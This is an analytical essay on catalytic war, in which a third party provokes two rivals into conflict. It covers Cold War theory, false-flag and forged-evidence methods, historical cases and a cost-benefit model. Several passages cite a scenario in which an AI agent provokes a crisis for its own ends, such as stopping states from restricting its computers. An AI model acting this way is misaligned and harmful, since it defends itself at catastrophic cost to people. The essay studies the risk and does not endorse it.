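# Catalytic war and the risk that a third party provokes conflict between rivals

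## The Cold War origins of the idea

A catalytic war is a war between two rivals that a third party deliberately sets off, often with an attack or a forgery that looks like the work of one of them. The term comes from the late 1950s, when strategists worried that a small nuclear power might start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Interest faded in the 1960s and returned after the Cold War. Later writers considered terrorists as the third party, and since 2021 some have asked how artificial intelligence (AI) might add to the risk, either as a tool for provoking a war or as the third party that provokes it.

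In the simplest version, a third party, C, wants to start a war between two hostile nuclear states, A and B. C secretly explodes a nuclear weapon in one of A's ports, perhaps in the hold of a merchant ship, and nobody claims responsibility. A's leaders know that B has nuclear weapons and might want to use them, and they hardly consider C. They have hours to decide whether B sent the bomb, or only minutes if they think more weapons are on the way. If they conclude that B did and strike, B strikes back.

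Attribution is strategists' term for the judgment of who carried out an attack. C's scheme needs A to get the attribution wrong and to act before learning of the mistake. Whether A would act that quickly depends a good deal on what weapons A and B have and where they keep them.

### Why a government might not wait

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect retaliation whose harm would outweigh any gain from the attack. It works only if the defender can still retaliate after being attacked. By 1956 analysts at RAND, the research organisation that advised the US Air Force, had introduced the terms "first strike" and "second strike". The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) defines a first strike as an attack that opens a nuclear war and aims to cripple the enemy's nuclear forces, and a second strike as the retaliation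 by the side that was attacked.

Many people in the 1950s assumed that a standoff would follow automatically once both superpowers had hydrogen bombs. Albert Wohlstetter of RAND attacked that assumption in his 1958 paper "The Delicate Balance of Terror". He argued that the United States would have to work and pay for a force that could survive a surprise attack and retaliate. In *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, Narang and Sagan call the paper arguably the most influential on nuclear strategy of the Cold War.

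Herman Kahn, another RAND strategist, calculated the danger in an essay on the arms race that the journal *Daedalus* published in 1960. American bombers used about fifty home bases. Suppose the Soviet Union secretly acquired 300 missiles and aimed six at each base, and each missile had an even chance of working. A base would survive only if all six of its missiles failed, which happens one time in 64. The chance that no base survives is therefore 63/64 raised to the fiftieth power, or about 45 per cent, slightly lower than the "better than even" chance Kahn gave. Kahn did not trust such calculations, since intelligence leaks and unreliable missiles could upset them, but he worried that a Soviet planner might.

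When forces are that exposed, the side that shoots first gains a great deal, which strategists call the first-strike advantage. This gives a frightened government a reason to fire on thin evidence, because the bombers it holds back may be destroyed within the hour. But when an hour's delay does no harm, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) wrote in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, "one can wait for better evidence". Forces that allow such a delay are called survivable, because enough of them would survive an attack to retaliate.

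A government without survivable forces can also launch on warning, firing its weapons when sensors report an incoming attack and before it lands. The weapons then escape destruction on the ground, but the decision depends on the sensors being right. Goldstein and Miller observed in 1962, in *Accidental War*, that the weeks of manoeuvre before a war in Clausewitz's day had shrunk to less than 15 minutes. *Accidental War* opens with an alarm on 24 November 1961, when a key electronic system failed at the nerve centre of North American air defence. For four minutes, the US Strategic Air Command thought the country might be under nuclear attack, and crews around the world rushed planes loaded with hydrogen bombs on to the runways. The commander suspected a signal failure and did not alert the President, who alone could order a missile countdown.

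Failed electronics caused those four minutes by accident. C would try to create a similar situation deliberately with a real explosion, so that a commander who suspected a fault would have much less reason to wait.

### The fourth country, and the Nth

When the State Department's *OIR Contribution to NIE 100-6-57* (1957) went to the US intelligence estimators, only the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom had nuclear weapons. Officials spoke of the "Fourth Country" problem and considered France and China the most likely candidates. The finished estimate of June 1957 was the first in a series that the CIA issued roughly every year, according to the National Security Archive. France became the fourth nuclear power when it tested a weapon in 1960. By then, strategists had begun to write of the Nth-country problem, with N standing for whichever country came next. They asked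 how each additional nuclear power would affect the danger of war.

Catalytic war was one of several ways that new nuclear powers might cause a war. In the Hudson Institute's *Some Problems in the Near Future*, Kahn imagined a quarrel over fishing rights in which somebody sets off a nuclear weapon or two as a demonstration, and local games of chicken that end in a miscalculation. In those scenarios the new nuclear powers blunder into wars of their own, whereas in a catalytic war a newcomer could start a war between other countries.

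Senior US officials were discussing the idea of catalytic war at least a year before the first theoretical paper on it. At a meeting of the National Security Council in early 1958, Harold Stassen, President Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, said that the Soviets feared the spread of nuclear weapons because some other nation might trigger a war that would end in an all-out exchange between the two superpowers. John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, agreed and added that the surest defence was a nuclear cut-off, meaning an end to the production of nuclear material for weapons. Stassen was giving an American's reading of Soviet fears, so his remark is better evidence of American concerns than of Soviet ones.

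Novelists also described catalytic war. In Nevil Shute's *On the Beach* (1957), the Albanians bomb Naples, and then a bomb of unknown origin falls on Tel Aviv. The Americans and British make threatening gestures at Cairo, bombs fall on Washington in reply, and the Americans retaliate against Russia. One character remarks that somebody had to decide within minutes and probably decided wrongly. Schelling retold the plot and thought it too easy, a caricature that included every possible ingredient, but he complained that novelists had been more explicit than analysts about how a war might start.

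No one knew how many Nth countries there would be. Goldstein and Miller cited a forecast by the scientist and novelist C. P. Snow that twelve countries would be able to make fissionable material by 1965. By the end of that year, five countries had tested a weapon. The two figures do not measure the same thing, because making the material is easier than building a bomb. The prospect of many new nuclear powers made catalytic war look urgent in 1960, but they emerged slowly, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

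### An attack without a return address

An anonymous attack was always possible with a bomb in a ship's hold, but submarines made an anonymous missile attack imaginable. A bomber or a land-based missile takes off from some country's territory, and radar operators who detect it early enough can tell roughly where it came from. A missile fired from a submerged submarine comes from open sea rather than from any country's territory. The United States sent its first submarine armed with Polaris missiles on patrol in November 1960.

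Kahn had already seen the difficulty. He imagined that an American Polaris submarine accidentally launched some missiles at the United States, and that its commander even reported the mistake before they landed. Soviet observers might see the explosions without knowing whose missiles they were, and decide that waiting was too dangerous. Even if the Soviets knew that none of their submarines was responsible, they might doubt that the Americans would wait to find out. The Americans could not be sure how much the Soviets had seen, and might feel safer striking than spending precious minutes convincing them that the United States knew they were innocent.

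The story describes an accident and involves no third country, and no small power owned a missile submarine in 1960. But a reader could easily replace the accident with a deliberate act by a third country, which would make it an anonymous attack whose victim could only guess who was responsible.

Polaris also supplied the best reason for patience, because a submarine that the enemy cannot find is about as survivable as a weapon gets. The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool (1961), in *On Escalation and Deterrence*, called the case for President Kennedy's enlarged Polaris budget "overwhelming", because mobile and protected forces allow their owner to react slowly. Polaris therefore made it harder to identify an attacker but also reduced the need to decide quickly. Which effect mattered more would depend on who had such submarines. If rivals A and B both had them and C did not, C was less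 likely to succeed in provoking a war between them.

### Burns, Kahn and Kobe

Arthur Lee Burns, an Australian political scientist, gave the subject its first theoretical treatment in "The Rationale of Catalytic War" (1959), which, as its title suggests, examined why a government might provoke one. Kahn's essay followed in 1960. Donald Kobe's "A Theory of Catalytic War" (1962), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, expressed the idea in matrices, or tables of numbers. Hayes (2018), in *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War*, lists Kobe's matrices for suspicion, retaliation, destruction, casualties and the utility of a catalytic war, meaning its net value to each country.

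The term "catalytic war" is a metaphor from chemistry. A catalyst speeds up a reaction between other substances and remains intact, and Hayes notes that a tiny amount is often enough. The metaphor matched the fear that a country with a few nuclear weapons would provoke a war that ruined the two superpowers, then gain standing because it had suffered least. Americans usually had China in mind.

A chemical catalyst works only on substances that can react anyway. Similarly, a third party can hardly start a war between two states that have no quarrel and no forces aimed at each other. The metaphor is weaker in implying that the third party would come out intact, as a catalyst does. Nothing in the strategic situation guarantees this, and Kahn doubted the whole idea partly because the third party would be running an enormous risk.

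### How likely the early writers thought it

Kahn listed catalytic war among five ways a nuclear war could start, and said that the order roughly followed his estimate of their probability.

1. Accidental war, from false alarms, human or mechanical error, or an officer acting without orders.
2. The "rationality of irrationality". A government commits itself to fight in order to make its opponent back down, as a driver does in a game of chicken. The opponent has done the same, and neither backs down.
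3. Calculation. A government concludes that war is the least bad of its choices, for instance because it expects the other side to attack.
4. Escalation, in which a crisis or a limited war grows.
5. Catalytic war.

He thought even accidental war was improbable, and listed it first only because the other four seemed less likely. He wrote that it would be hard to convince him that the chance of accidental war was more than one in ten a year, but added that one in a hundred would also be unsatisfactory. At one in a hundred, the chance of getting through fifty years without such a war is only about 60 per cent. He gave no figure for catalytic war, which came last on his list.

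Kahn gave two reasons for doubting what he called the "ambitious" version, in which the third, fourth or fifth power in the world arranges for the top two to knock each other out. First, the danger to the country that triggered the war was so great that he found it hard to believe any government could decide to do it and carry it out. Second, and more important to him, the United States and the Soviet Union would probably adopt slow-reacting systems with many stops on the way to all-out war. A third party that tried hard enough, with large enough forces, might still succeed. Kahn thought a "desperate" version much more likely, in which a country that is losing a war believes a bigger war would save it, though he admitted that his own examples looked somewhat implausible.

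Kahn's more important reason for ranking catalytic war low was that he expected the superpowers to make their forces less vulnerable and a first strike less attractive. In the same essay, he reported that almost all authorities saw great advantages in striking first "at present", and he described bomber bases that a few hundred missiles could wipe out. If the superpowers had kept their forces vulnerable and ready to launch quickly, his reasoning would have been much less reassuring.

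A year later, Pool observed that analysts of nuclear war concentrated on the deliberate strategic strike and added accidental and catalytic war as "afterthoughts". He objected only that they treated escalation as an afterthought too, when it was "by all odds, the most important case". He reasoned that neither superpower was likely to launch a nuclear strike on the other in the next ten years, because neither could hope to escape unacceptable damage in return. In his view, a government would use its strategic weapons only if it felt in overwhelming danger, and that danger arises during smaller struggles, when the losing side looks for a way to change the terms of the fight.

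Kahn ranked escalation fourth and Pool ranked it first, but neither took catalytic war very seriously. Pool's argument suggests that C's best opening would come during a limited war, though he did not draw this conclusion himself. In a quiet year, both governments would have every reason to investigate an explosion, whereas in the middle of a limited war they would already feel the overwhelming danger he described. Schelling did not treat catalytic war as a separate category. He listed somebody's "mischief" alongside accidents and false alarms as something that might precipitate a decision for war, and he thought the decision was what mattered.

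These estimates are informed judgments about something that had never happened, and none rests on data. They depend heavily on each writer's assumptions about the forces of the coming decade.

### Decline and return

When China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964, the fear of catalytic war was already subsiding, according to Hayes, because both superpowers could clearly retaliate with overwhelming force against any small state that tried it. Chinese nuclear rhetoric softened once the Cultural Revolution ended, and the fear receded further. Hayes attributes part of the superpowers' shared interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons to this fear.

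He dates its return to the end of the Cold War. The collapse of the Soviet Union suddenly left several new states with nuclear weapons on their soil. India and Pakistan built up their forces in quick succession, and North Korea followed slowly. Evidence also emerged that insurgents and terrorist networks were trying to acquire a bomb. In his 2010 article "After a Terrorist Nuclear Attack", the strategic studies scholar Robert Ayson thought it "just possible" that an act of nuclear terrorism could set off a chain of events ending in a massive exchange between nuclear states.

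Kahn's calculation changes if the third party is a terrorist group, because such a group has no cities for a superpower to destroy. The threat of retaliation that reassured people about China in the 1960s would deter it much less. Kahn's other reason for doubt, that forces react slowly and have many points at which they can stop, applies whoever the third party is. Hayes reports that analysts put the annual chance of an inadvertent nuclear war between states, from all causes, at between 0.1 and 1 per cent, but he says these figures have no objective basis.

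The terrorist version still required C to obtain a nuclear weapon, or at least radioactive material. In *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2021), James Johnson dropped that requirement. He acknowledged that many considered the old concept unworkable, but argued that AI-assisted digital deception was becoming a more accessible way to provoke a nuclear confrontation than acquiring a bomb. In a summary for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he noted that a catalytic nuclear war has never occurred.

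The most recently proposed third party is an AI system. In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, published in September 2026, the nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda (2026) took up what he called an "old problem". In nearly all the literature he knew, the third party was a smaller nuclear state, an ally of a nuclear state or, more recently, a terrorist group, and in the work on AI, humans still directed the plot. Panda proposed that an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction, could provoke the conflict for its own ends. He had not seen anyone else write about this and thought his post might be the first.

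## What counts as a catalytic war

Panda's definition of catalytic nuclear war covers wars between nuclear-armed states and also crises already under way that the third party makes worse. Lin gives a broader definition in *Escalation Dynamics and Conflict Termination in Cyberspace*, a 2012 article on how conflicts between states' hackers might grow. He says catalytic escalation occurs when a third party provokes two others into conflict, with or without nuclear weapons. He counts any rise in the scope or intensity of a conflict as escalation, including a rise from zero.

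Spelled out, the idea has four conditions:

1. Two rivals, A and B, go to war or come much closer to it.
2. The third party, C, is distinct from both and takes orders from neither.
3. C acts deliberately, and the conflict between A and B is part of what C is trying to bring about.
4. Without C's act, the conflict would not have come when it did or gone as far as it did.

It can be hard to tell whether C is distinct from both rivals, especially when C is a militant group. A group that bombs A on its own initiative, hoping to start a war between A and B, is a third party, but if B's intelligence service ordered the bombing, B attacked A and there is no third party. India and Pakistan have argued for decades over roughly this question, after attacks in India by groups based in Pakistan. A rogue officer in A's missile force is not a third party, because he belongs to one of the rivals. Kahn classed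 that case as accidental war.

The word "deliberately" is also ambiguous, because a deliberate act can start a war that the actor did not intend. A hacker might break into a military network to steal blueprints, for example, and the victim might blame its rival and attack. Panda excludes such cases by adding that C provokes the conflict because it has something to gain from it. C need not want bloodshed for its own sake. An oil exporter that provokes a war between two competitors in order to profit from it meets the condition. A spy agency that steals blueprints knowing that its intrusion might start a war does not, because its aim is to get the blueprints.

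The last condition is the hardest to check, because nobody can rerun a crisis without C. A provocation that brings a war forward by several years meets it, even if A and B would eventually have fought anyway. A bomb that goes off after A has ordered its attack is too late to meet it.

### Whether C has to deceive anyone

Most catalytic scenarios involve deception, because if A knows that C planted a bomb, A has good reason to attack C and none to attack B. Yet neither Panda's definition nor Lin's mentions deception. Lin introduces it only in his example, in which C attacks A, A blames B and retaliates, and B believes that A has attacked it without provocation.

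Catalytic war usually involves deception but does not require it. Suppose B has promised to defend C, and C openly starts a conflict with A to draw B in. B may still decide that it has to fight, because its other allies are watching to see whether it keeps its promises. A definition that required deception would exclude this case, even though C deliberately caused a war between A and B.

### The forms it can take

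In an anonymous attack, such as the bomb in the merchant ship, C plants no evidence against B and relies on A's leaders to suspect B. There is no forgery to expose, but C cannot control whom A blames. If A has two enemies, it may attack the one that C hoped to spare.

In a false-flag attack, C tries to make A believe that B is responsible. C might use weapons of a type that only B is known to own, or route a cyberattack through computers in B's capital. Lin thought that the anonymity of computer networks might make false flags easier in cyberattacks than in attacks with physical weapons. In 1954, in what became known as the Lavon affair, Israeli agents bombed American and British sites in Egypt, intending Egyptians to take the blame. Planting evidence has a drawback for C, because it gives investigators something to examine.

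In a double-sided attack, C hits both rivals and leads each to blame the other. In his summary for the Modern War Institute, Johnson imagines a non-state group doing this with manipulated data and a flood of social media posts. One state, convinced that its rival is about to attack, strikes first, and the rival sees the strike as unprovoked aggression. After an ordinary false flag, B knows it is innocent and is unharmed, so it can calmly deny the charge and offer to help investigate. After a double-sided attack, B is angry too and may take A's accusation for a cover story. But C has to fool two intelligence services, and if the two governments share their evidence, they may discover that the same party attacked them both.

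C can also provoke a war without attacking anyone, by forging evidence that convinces A that B is about to strike. Johnson's examples include fake satellite images of mobile missile launchers on the move, and a faked video of one state's commanders plotting a first strike, which C leaks into the other state's intelligence system. Panda adds counterfeit messages from one government to the other during a crisis. In a cruder case in 2016, a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister warned Israel on Twitter that his country was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry then said the story was fictitious. The episode shows how a forged threat can provoke a nuclear state, although the site may have wanted only to attract readers.

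C can use open provocation to draw an ally into a conflict. Panda notes that C may want to pull a nuclear-armed patron into its own dispute, or to create the conditions in which an ally invokes a patron's promise of protection. Strategists call such a promise extended deterrence when the patron undertakes to deter attacks on its ally as well as on itself. C provokes A until A hits back, then asks B to honour its promise. C may well lie about who started the fight, but it does not hide its involvement.

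### Pretexts, proxies and accidents

On the evening of 31 August 1939, SS men posing as Poles seized the German radio station at Gleiwitz, near the Polish border, and broadcast a short message in Polish. They left behind the body of Franciszek Honiok, a Silesian with Polish sympathies whom the Gestapo had arrested the day before. Germany invaded Poland the next morning. On 26 November, shells hit the Soviet village of Mainila, close to Finland. The Soviet government blamed Finland, which denied responsibility and proposed a joint investigation. The Red Army invaded Finland on 30 November. Most historians conclude that the Soviets fired the shells themselves.

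Gleiwitz and Mainila were false flags, and a war followed each of them, but neither war was catalytic. In each case, the government that staged the incident was one of the two belligerents. It had already decided to attack and wanted a pretext that would mislead everyone else. In a catalytic war with a false flag, C fools the attacker. Better evidence about who staged the incident might therefore save A from C's scheme, but it would not have changed the German or Soviet decision in 1939, because both governments already knew the truth.

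In a proxy war, one of the rivals sponsors a group that fights the other. The United States armed Afghan guerrillas against Soviet troops in the 1980s to hurt the Soviet Union without fighting it. A third party in a catalytic war wants the two rivals to fight each other directly.

Accidental and inadvertent wars have no provocateur. Lin calls escalation accidental when an operation has direct effects that the people who ordered it did not intend, as when a weapon hits the wrong target. He calls it inadvertent when one side deliberately does something that it does not consider escalatory but the other side does. A might mean to show mild displeasure, but B might see a major attack and reply in kind. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, uses "inadvertent" more broadly, for escalation that results from any military operation or threat that was not intended to escalate.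 If malware aimed at a conventional weapons network spread by mistake into a nuclear one, the result would be accidental in Lin's terms and inadvertent in Acton's. Bad information can have the same effect without a provocateur, as a false AI-generated report about a Chinese ship showed.

Writers do not always keep these terms apart. Johnson introduces his scenarios of deliberate provocation as ways in which someone might "accidentally or inadvertently" drag two nuclear rivals into conflict. Those words fit the rivals, since neither planned the war, but they don't fit C, which did. Kahn's phrase "arranged accidents" is better. He warned in 1962 that once small nations had nuclear weapons, the danger of arranged accidents would grow along with the danger of real ones (quoted in *Herman Kahn*, John Wohlstetter's 2010 compendium of Kahn's writings).

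### Bait and bleed

The political scientist John Mearsheimer uses the term "bait and bleed" for a strategy in which a state lures its rivals into a long war of attrition while it stays out and keeps its strength. His example is Catherine the Great of Russia, who told her secretary in 1791 that she was racking her brains for a way to entangle Austria and Prussia in France, because she had unfinished business and wanted them busy elsewhere. By the following summer both were at war with France, and Russian troops had marched into Poland.

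If bait and bleed works, the result is a catalytic war. But bait and bleed is a strategy meant to exhaust both sides slowly, while "catalytic war" describes only the outcome, so it also covers cases where C had another motive or wanted a quick war. Catherine's case also shows how hard it can be to establish what caused a war. Her intention is on record in her own words, but France declared war on Austria in April 1792, and all three governments had their own reasons to fight, so her encouragement may have made little difference.

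Mearsheimer distinguishes bait and bleed from "bloodletting", in which the rivals have gone to war on their own and a third state tries to keep them fighting. Harry Truman, then a senator, suggested in 1941 that the United States should help whichever of Germany and the Soviet Union was losing. That would have made the war longer, but it would have been catalytic escalation in Lin's sense only if it had also made the war wider or more intense.

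### Narang's catalytic posture

The political scientist Vipin Narang uses "catalytic" in a different sense, to describe a type of nuclear posture, meaning a state's combination of nuclear forces, doctrines, plans and rules for their use. His 2014 book *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (reviewed by Shaw for the Arms Control Association in *Posture Matters, but Stability Matters More*) sorts the postures of the smaller nuclear powers into three types. A state with a catalytic posture tries to make a superpower intervene on its behalf. A state with an assured-retaliation posture threatens to answer a nuclear attack in kind, and one with an asymmetric-escalation posture threatens to use nuclear weapons first, in response to a conventional attack.

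When such a state is in serious danger, it signals that it may have to use its bomb, so that its alarmed patron will step in first. South Africa's planners, for example, meant to reveal their bombs privately to Western governments if an invasion threatened, and to test one openly if that brought no help.

Narang expects states to choose this posture when they think they have a reliable patron. In McAllister, Coe and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 17* (2015), Andrew Coe found the three categories convincing but questioned how Narang had measured reliability. Narang counted Israel as having a reliable patron from 1966 to 1990, although the United States was slow to help it early in the 1973 war. He also counted South Africa as having one, while admitting that the chance of American intervention may have been only slightly above zero. Coe objected that the term "reliable" means nothing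 at those odds, because China, France and India could have hoped for as much.

A state with a "catalytic posture" hopes to get a patron to intervene and protect it, ideally before the fighting gets worse, rather than to start a war between others. It is already a party to the conflict, and its signal works only if the patron knows who sent it. For Narang, the third party is the patron that the weaker state tries to move, whereas in a catalytic war it is the actor that provokes the conflict.

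Narang (2010), in *Posturing for Peace?*, writes that Pakistan changed from a catalytic posture to asymmetric escalation in 1998, when India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons. Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, examine five crises in the region that ended with American mediation. An outside power that talks two rivals out of a war does the reverse of what the third party in a catalytic war does. The two meanings of "catalytic" overlap only when a state signals in the hope that its patron will join the war against its enemy, which is open provocation.

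### Hard cases

Suppose C wants A and B to put their forces on alert for a week, so that its patron pays attention, but very much wants to avoid a war. Panda counts this as catalytic, and the four conditions allow it, since they include rivals who come much closer to war. If A and B then lose control and fight, calling the war an accident would understate C's responsibility, because the war grew out of a crisis that C set out to cause. The case weakens Kahn's point about the danger to the country that triggers the war, because a government that would never risk a war might still try to provoke a crisis.

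C may also want one of the rivals to win. On 27 October 1941 President Roosevelt told Americans that he had a secret German map on which Hitler's planners had divided South America into five vassal states. Many historians believe that British intelligence forged it. Britain was already fighting Germany and wanted the United States to join the war and Germany to lose. Britain still counts as a third party, because the war in question is the one between the United States and Germany. But the case does not meet the causal requirement for a catalytic war, because the United States went to war after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and Germany declared war on it, and would almost certainly have done so without the map.

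Most allies that exaggerate a threat are not trying to start a war. C might inflate the number of B's missiles to get more military aid from A. Even if A later fights B partly because of those numbers, C did not intend the war, so it is not catalytic. It would be catalytic if C inflated the numbers to make A attack and A would not have attacked otherwise. In practice, A's own officials may want the war and welcome the excuse, in which case C's claim is closer to a pretext.

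Acton worries that a third party could cause a war by mistake if it carried out a cyber operation during a tense confrontation and one rival blamed the other. For example, a country with no part in the quarrel might be spying on American early-warning systems during a war between the United States and Russia. Washington might conclude that Moscow was trying to weaken American missile defences before a nuclear attack. As Acton pointed out in 2020, declared US policy explicitly left open a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on such systems. Although he writes of a "catalyst" for escalation, one that might look fairly harmless to whoever set it off, nobody in this scenario wants a war, so it is inadvertent escalation rather than catalytic war. The victim could not tell the two apart at the time, but the difference matters for prevention because a threat to punish provocateurs will not deter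 spies who don't know they are provoking anyone.

The First World War counts as a catalytic war only under a loose definition. John Wohlstetter's summary of Kahn's categories gives it as the example of a war that a third party started. The assassins at Sarajevo and Austria-Hungary both helped bring Germany and Russia to war, but there is little sign that either intended to. The assassins wanted to free the South Slavs from Habsburg rule, and Austria-Hungary wanted to crush Serbia, preferably without Russian interference. If 1914 counts, so does any small quarrel that draws in large allies, and intent is no longer required.

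The table sorts the main cases by the four conditions.

| Case | Who acts | What they want | Deception | Result | Catalytic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous bomb in A's port | Outside state or group | War between A and B | Hides its role | A attacks B | Yes |
| False flag | Outside state or group | War between A and B | Frames B | A attacks B | Yes |
| Double-sided attack | Outside state or group | War between A and B | Frames each rival to the other | Either may strike first | Yes |
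| Forged evidence of a coming attack | Outside state or group | War between A and B | Fakes a threat | A strikes to pre-empt B | Yes |
| Open provocation | B's ally | B's help against A | None needed | B fights A | Yes |
| Provocation for the sake of a crisis | Outside state or group | Alarm, without war | Usual | Crisis, perhaps war | Yes, as escalation |
| Roosevelt's map, 1941 | Probably British intelligence | American entry and German defeat | Forgery | War came for other reasons | No, for lack of cause |
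| Catherine the Great, 1791 | Russia | Austria and Prussia busy in France | None needed | War, with doubtful Russian influence | Only if her efforts mattered |
| Ally inflates a threat | A's ally | Usually arms or attention | Exaggeration | Varies | Only if it wants a war and causes one |
| Gleiwitz and Mainila, 1939 | A belligerent | A pretext for its own attack | Frames the victim | Invasion | No |
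| Afghan proxy war, 1980s | One of the rivals | To hurt the other without fighting it | Some secrecy | Long local war | No |
| Spying that A blames on B | Outside state or hacker | Information | Hides its role, frames nobody | Possible escalation | No, inadvertent |
| Narang's catalytic posture | A party to the conflict | Protection by a patron | None needed | Patron steps in, if it works | No |

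## Why a third party might want others to fight

Most governments lose when other countries go to war. Their exporters lose customers, shipping costs rise and refugees arrive at the border. A government or group that provokes a war must expect a gain large enough to outweigh these losses and the risk of getting caught.

### What a state could gain

Early theorists imagined a government that wanted to gain standing by suffering least, which it could do without enlarging its own forces. Suppose A and B are each ten times as strong as C. If a war destroys 95 per cent of their strength and spares C, C ends up twice as strong as either of them.

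C may settle for distracting the rivals rather than ruining them. Rivals that are busy with each other have fewer troops and less attention to spare for C, which is what Catherine the Great wanted from Austria and Prussia. Panda suggests that even an AI system might want a crisis between two states if both were about to restrict the computers it runs on.

A state that is losing a war may hope that its patron's intervention or a wider war will save it. Kahn had good reason to think this desperate version more likely than the ambitious one, because a government that already expects defeat has less to lose by gambling than a secure one does, and may accept terrible odds.

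### Groups that want the destruction itself

Ayson's 2010 article considered terrorist groups as the third party that might set off a catalytic war, a role Cold War writers had given to small nuclear states. He wrote mainly about consequences rather than motives, and a group could set off a war by devastating a city without having wanted that war.

A few groups have wanted to bring on the apocalypse. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, a study of whether terrorists could destroy humanity, cite the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the cult had to cause the apocalypse and that he would emerge from it as a new Christ. Aum sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as a device for causing earthquakes. In March 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people. Historians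 usually attribute the timing to a police raid the cult was expecting, and Aum did not frame a foreign state for the attack. The case is good evidence that such a motive exists, but not that anyone who has it knows how to start a war.

Religious visions of a purified world can lead a group to want humanity destroyed. Kallenborn and Ackerman also describe environmentalists who want humanity gone for the sake of other species, and a philosophical argument that ending all life would end all suffering, though they know of no group that has explicitly adopted the argument. Any group that wanted to destroy humanity would have a practical reason to provoke a war between states, because it could not plausibly build or steal enough nuclear weapons to kill everyone on its own. But it might still object to a nuclear war if it needed the planet to remain habitable. RISE, a radical environmental group,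 wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries.

Hayes cites a count of more than 6,900 organisations associated with political violence, protest or crime in 2011. He thinks a few non-state groups have shown that they want to acquire nuclear weapons, and possibly that they could. Presumably even fewer want to use them to make two states fight.

### Why C might think better of it

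C might not escape the effects of a war it started. In Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*, people in Melbourne wait to die as fallout drifts south from a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere. Shute exaggerated the reach of the fallout, but smoke from burning cities could ruin harvests far from the fighting. Even if C became the leading power, it would lose many of its customers, lenders and suppliers. These dangers are a strong reason not to start an all-out nuclear war, but a much weaker one if C wants a crisis or a conventional war on another continent.

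C also has to consider what happens if A and B find out. Hayes thinks the early American fear of China reflected a dismissive view of its leaders' rationality, since China would soon have two nuclear enemies targeting its cities. The National Academies report that near-certain attribution and retaliation may deter some groups, but that others, such as ISIS and American accelerationists (extremists who want to hasten the collapse of society), seek retaliation in order to start a wider war. Even a state might escape punishment if its plot succeeded completely, because A and B would have little left to punish it with, but a plot that failed or only partly succeeded would be more dangerous for C.

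Kallenborn and Ackerman add that C cannot control the result. The plot depends on particular leaders reacting in particular ways to what they see, and people are not that predictable. A might do nothing, or attack C's own patron. They think such a plot could work only when tensions between the rivals are already very high, which makes it opportunistic as well as unreliable.

How much control a third party needs over the crisis depends on its aim. A cult that wants mass destruction would hardly care which rival strikes first. A government that wants a week of alarm but no war has less reason to worry about fallout, but it needs much finer control because it must frighten both sides without provoking an attack.

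### The gamble in numbers

C's choice comes down to an inequality. The plot is worth attempting if

qG > dP + c

where q is the chance that it succeeds, G is the gain from success after subtracting any harm the war does to C, d is the chance of discovery, P is the punishment that would follow, and c is the cost of mounting the plot. Kobe's tables for suspicion, retaliation and utility cover much the same ground.

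The numbers below are illustrative. Success is worth 100 and has a 1 per cent chance, so qG is 1 throughout. At first, d is 30 per cent, P is 50 and c is 5.

| Case | qG | dP + c | Worth attempting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 1 | 15 + 5 = 20 | No |
| Plot costs nothing | 1 | 15 + 0 = 15 | No |
| Discovery falls to 1% | 1 | 0.5 + 5 = 5.5 | No |
| Costs nothing, discovery 1% | 1 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | Yes |
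| C does not care about punishment | 1 | 0 + 5 = 5 | No |
| C does not care, and cost falls to 0.5 | 1 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | Yes |

For a government with cities and trade to lose, the danger of discovery is the main obstacle. Even if the plot cost nothing (c = 0), the chance of discovery, d, would still have to fall below 2 per cent before the government would go ahead.

A group that does not fear punishment is limited mainly by cost and skill, and one that welcomes retaliation would count P as a benefit. Lack of skill raises c, because the group has to buy or learn what it needs, and lowers q. Cheaper tools therefore matter most for such groups. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, judge that AI help with planning will probably lead to more terrorist attacks and make more of them succeed. A lone attacker can get advice from an AI system without the risk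 of confiding in another person. Kempkey et al. expect physical obstacles to keep limiting the damage, and their judgments concern the direction of the change, not its size.

The inequality is a simplification. The chance of success, q, is the chance that A blames B multiplied by the chance that blame leads to force. If each is 10 per cent, q is 1 per cent. Discovery and success also affect each other, since A has little reason to attack B if it catches C in time.

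### How a provocation can work in the open

C may not always need to hide. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) presents a model in which provocation works even though everyone knows who the provocateur is and what he wants.

The leaders of A and B each choose, at the same moment, between an aggressive action and a peaceful one. The aggressive action could be hard bargaining, sending troops to a disputed border, or war. Each leader's payoff depends on both choices:

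| | Other leader is aggressive | Other leader is peaceful |
|---|---|---|
| Leader is aggressive | −k | m − k |
| Leader is peaceful | −L | 0 |

Here k is what aggression costs the leader, a figure that his rival does not know. The advantage of being aggressive against a peaceful rival is m, and L is the loss from being peaceful when the rival is aggressive. If the rival has a chance h of being aggressive, a leader who chooses aggression over peace gains

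m − k + (L − m)h.

When L is larger than m, this gain rises with h, so the more each leader expects the other to be aggressive, the more willing he is to be aggressive himself. Economists call such actions strategic complements. A leader whose k is below m is always aggressive, and one whose k is above L is always peaceful. A leader whose k is between m and L does what he expects his rival to do.

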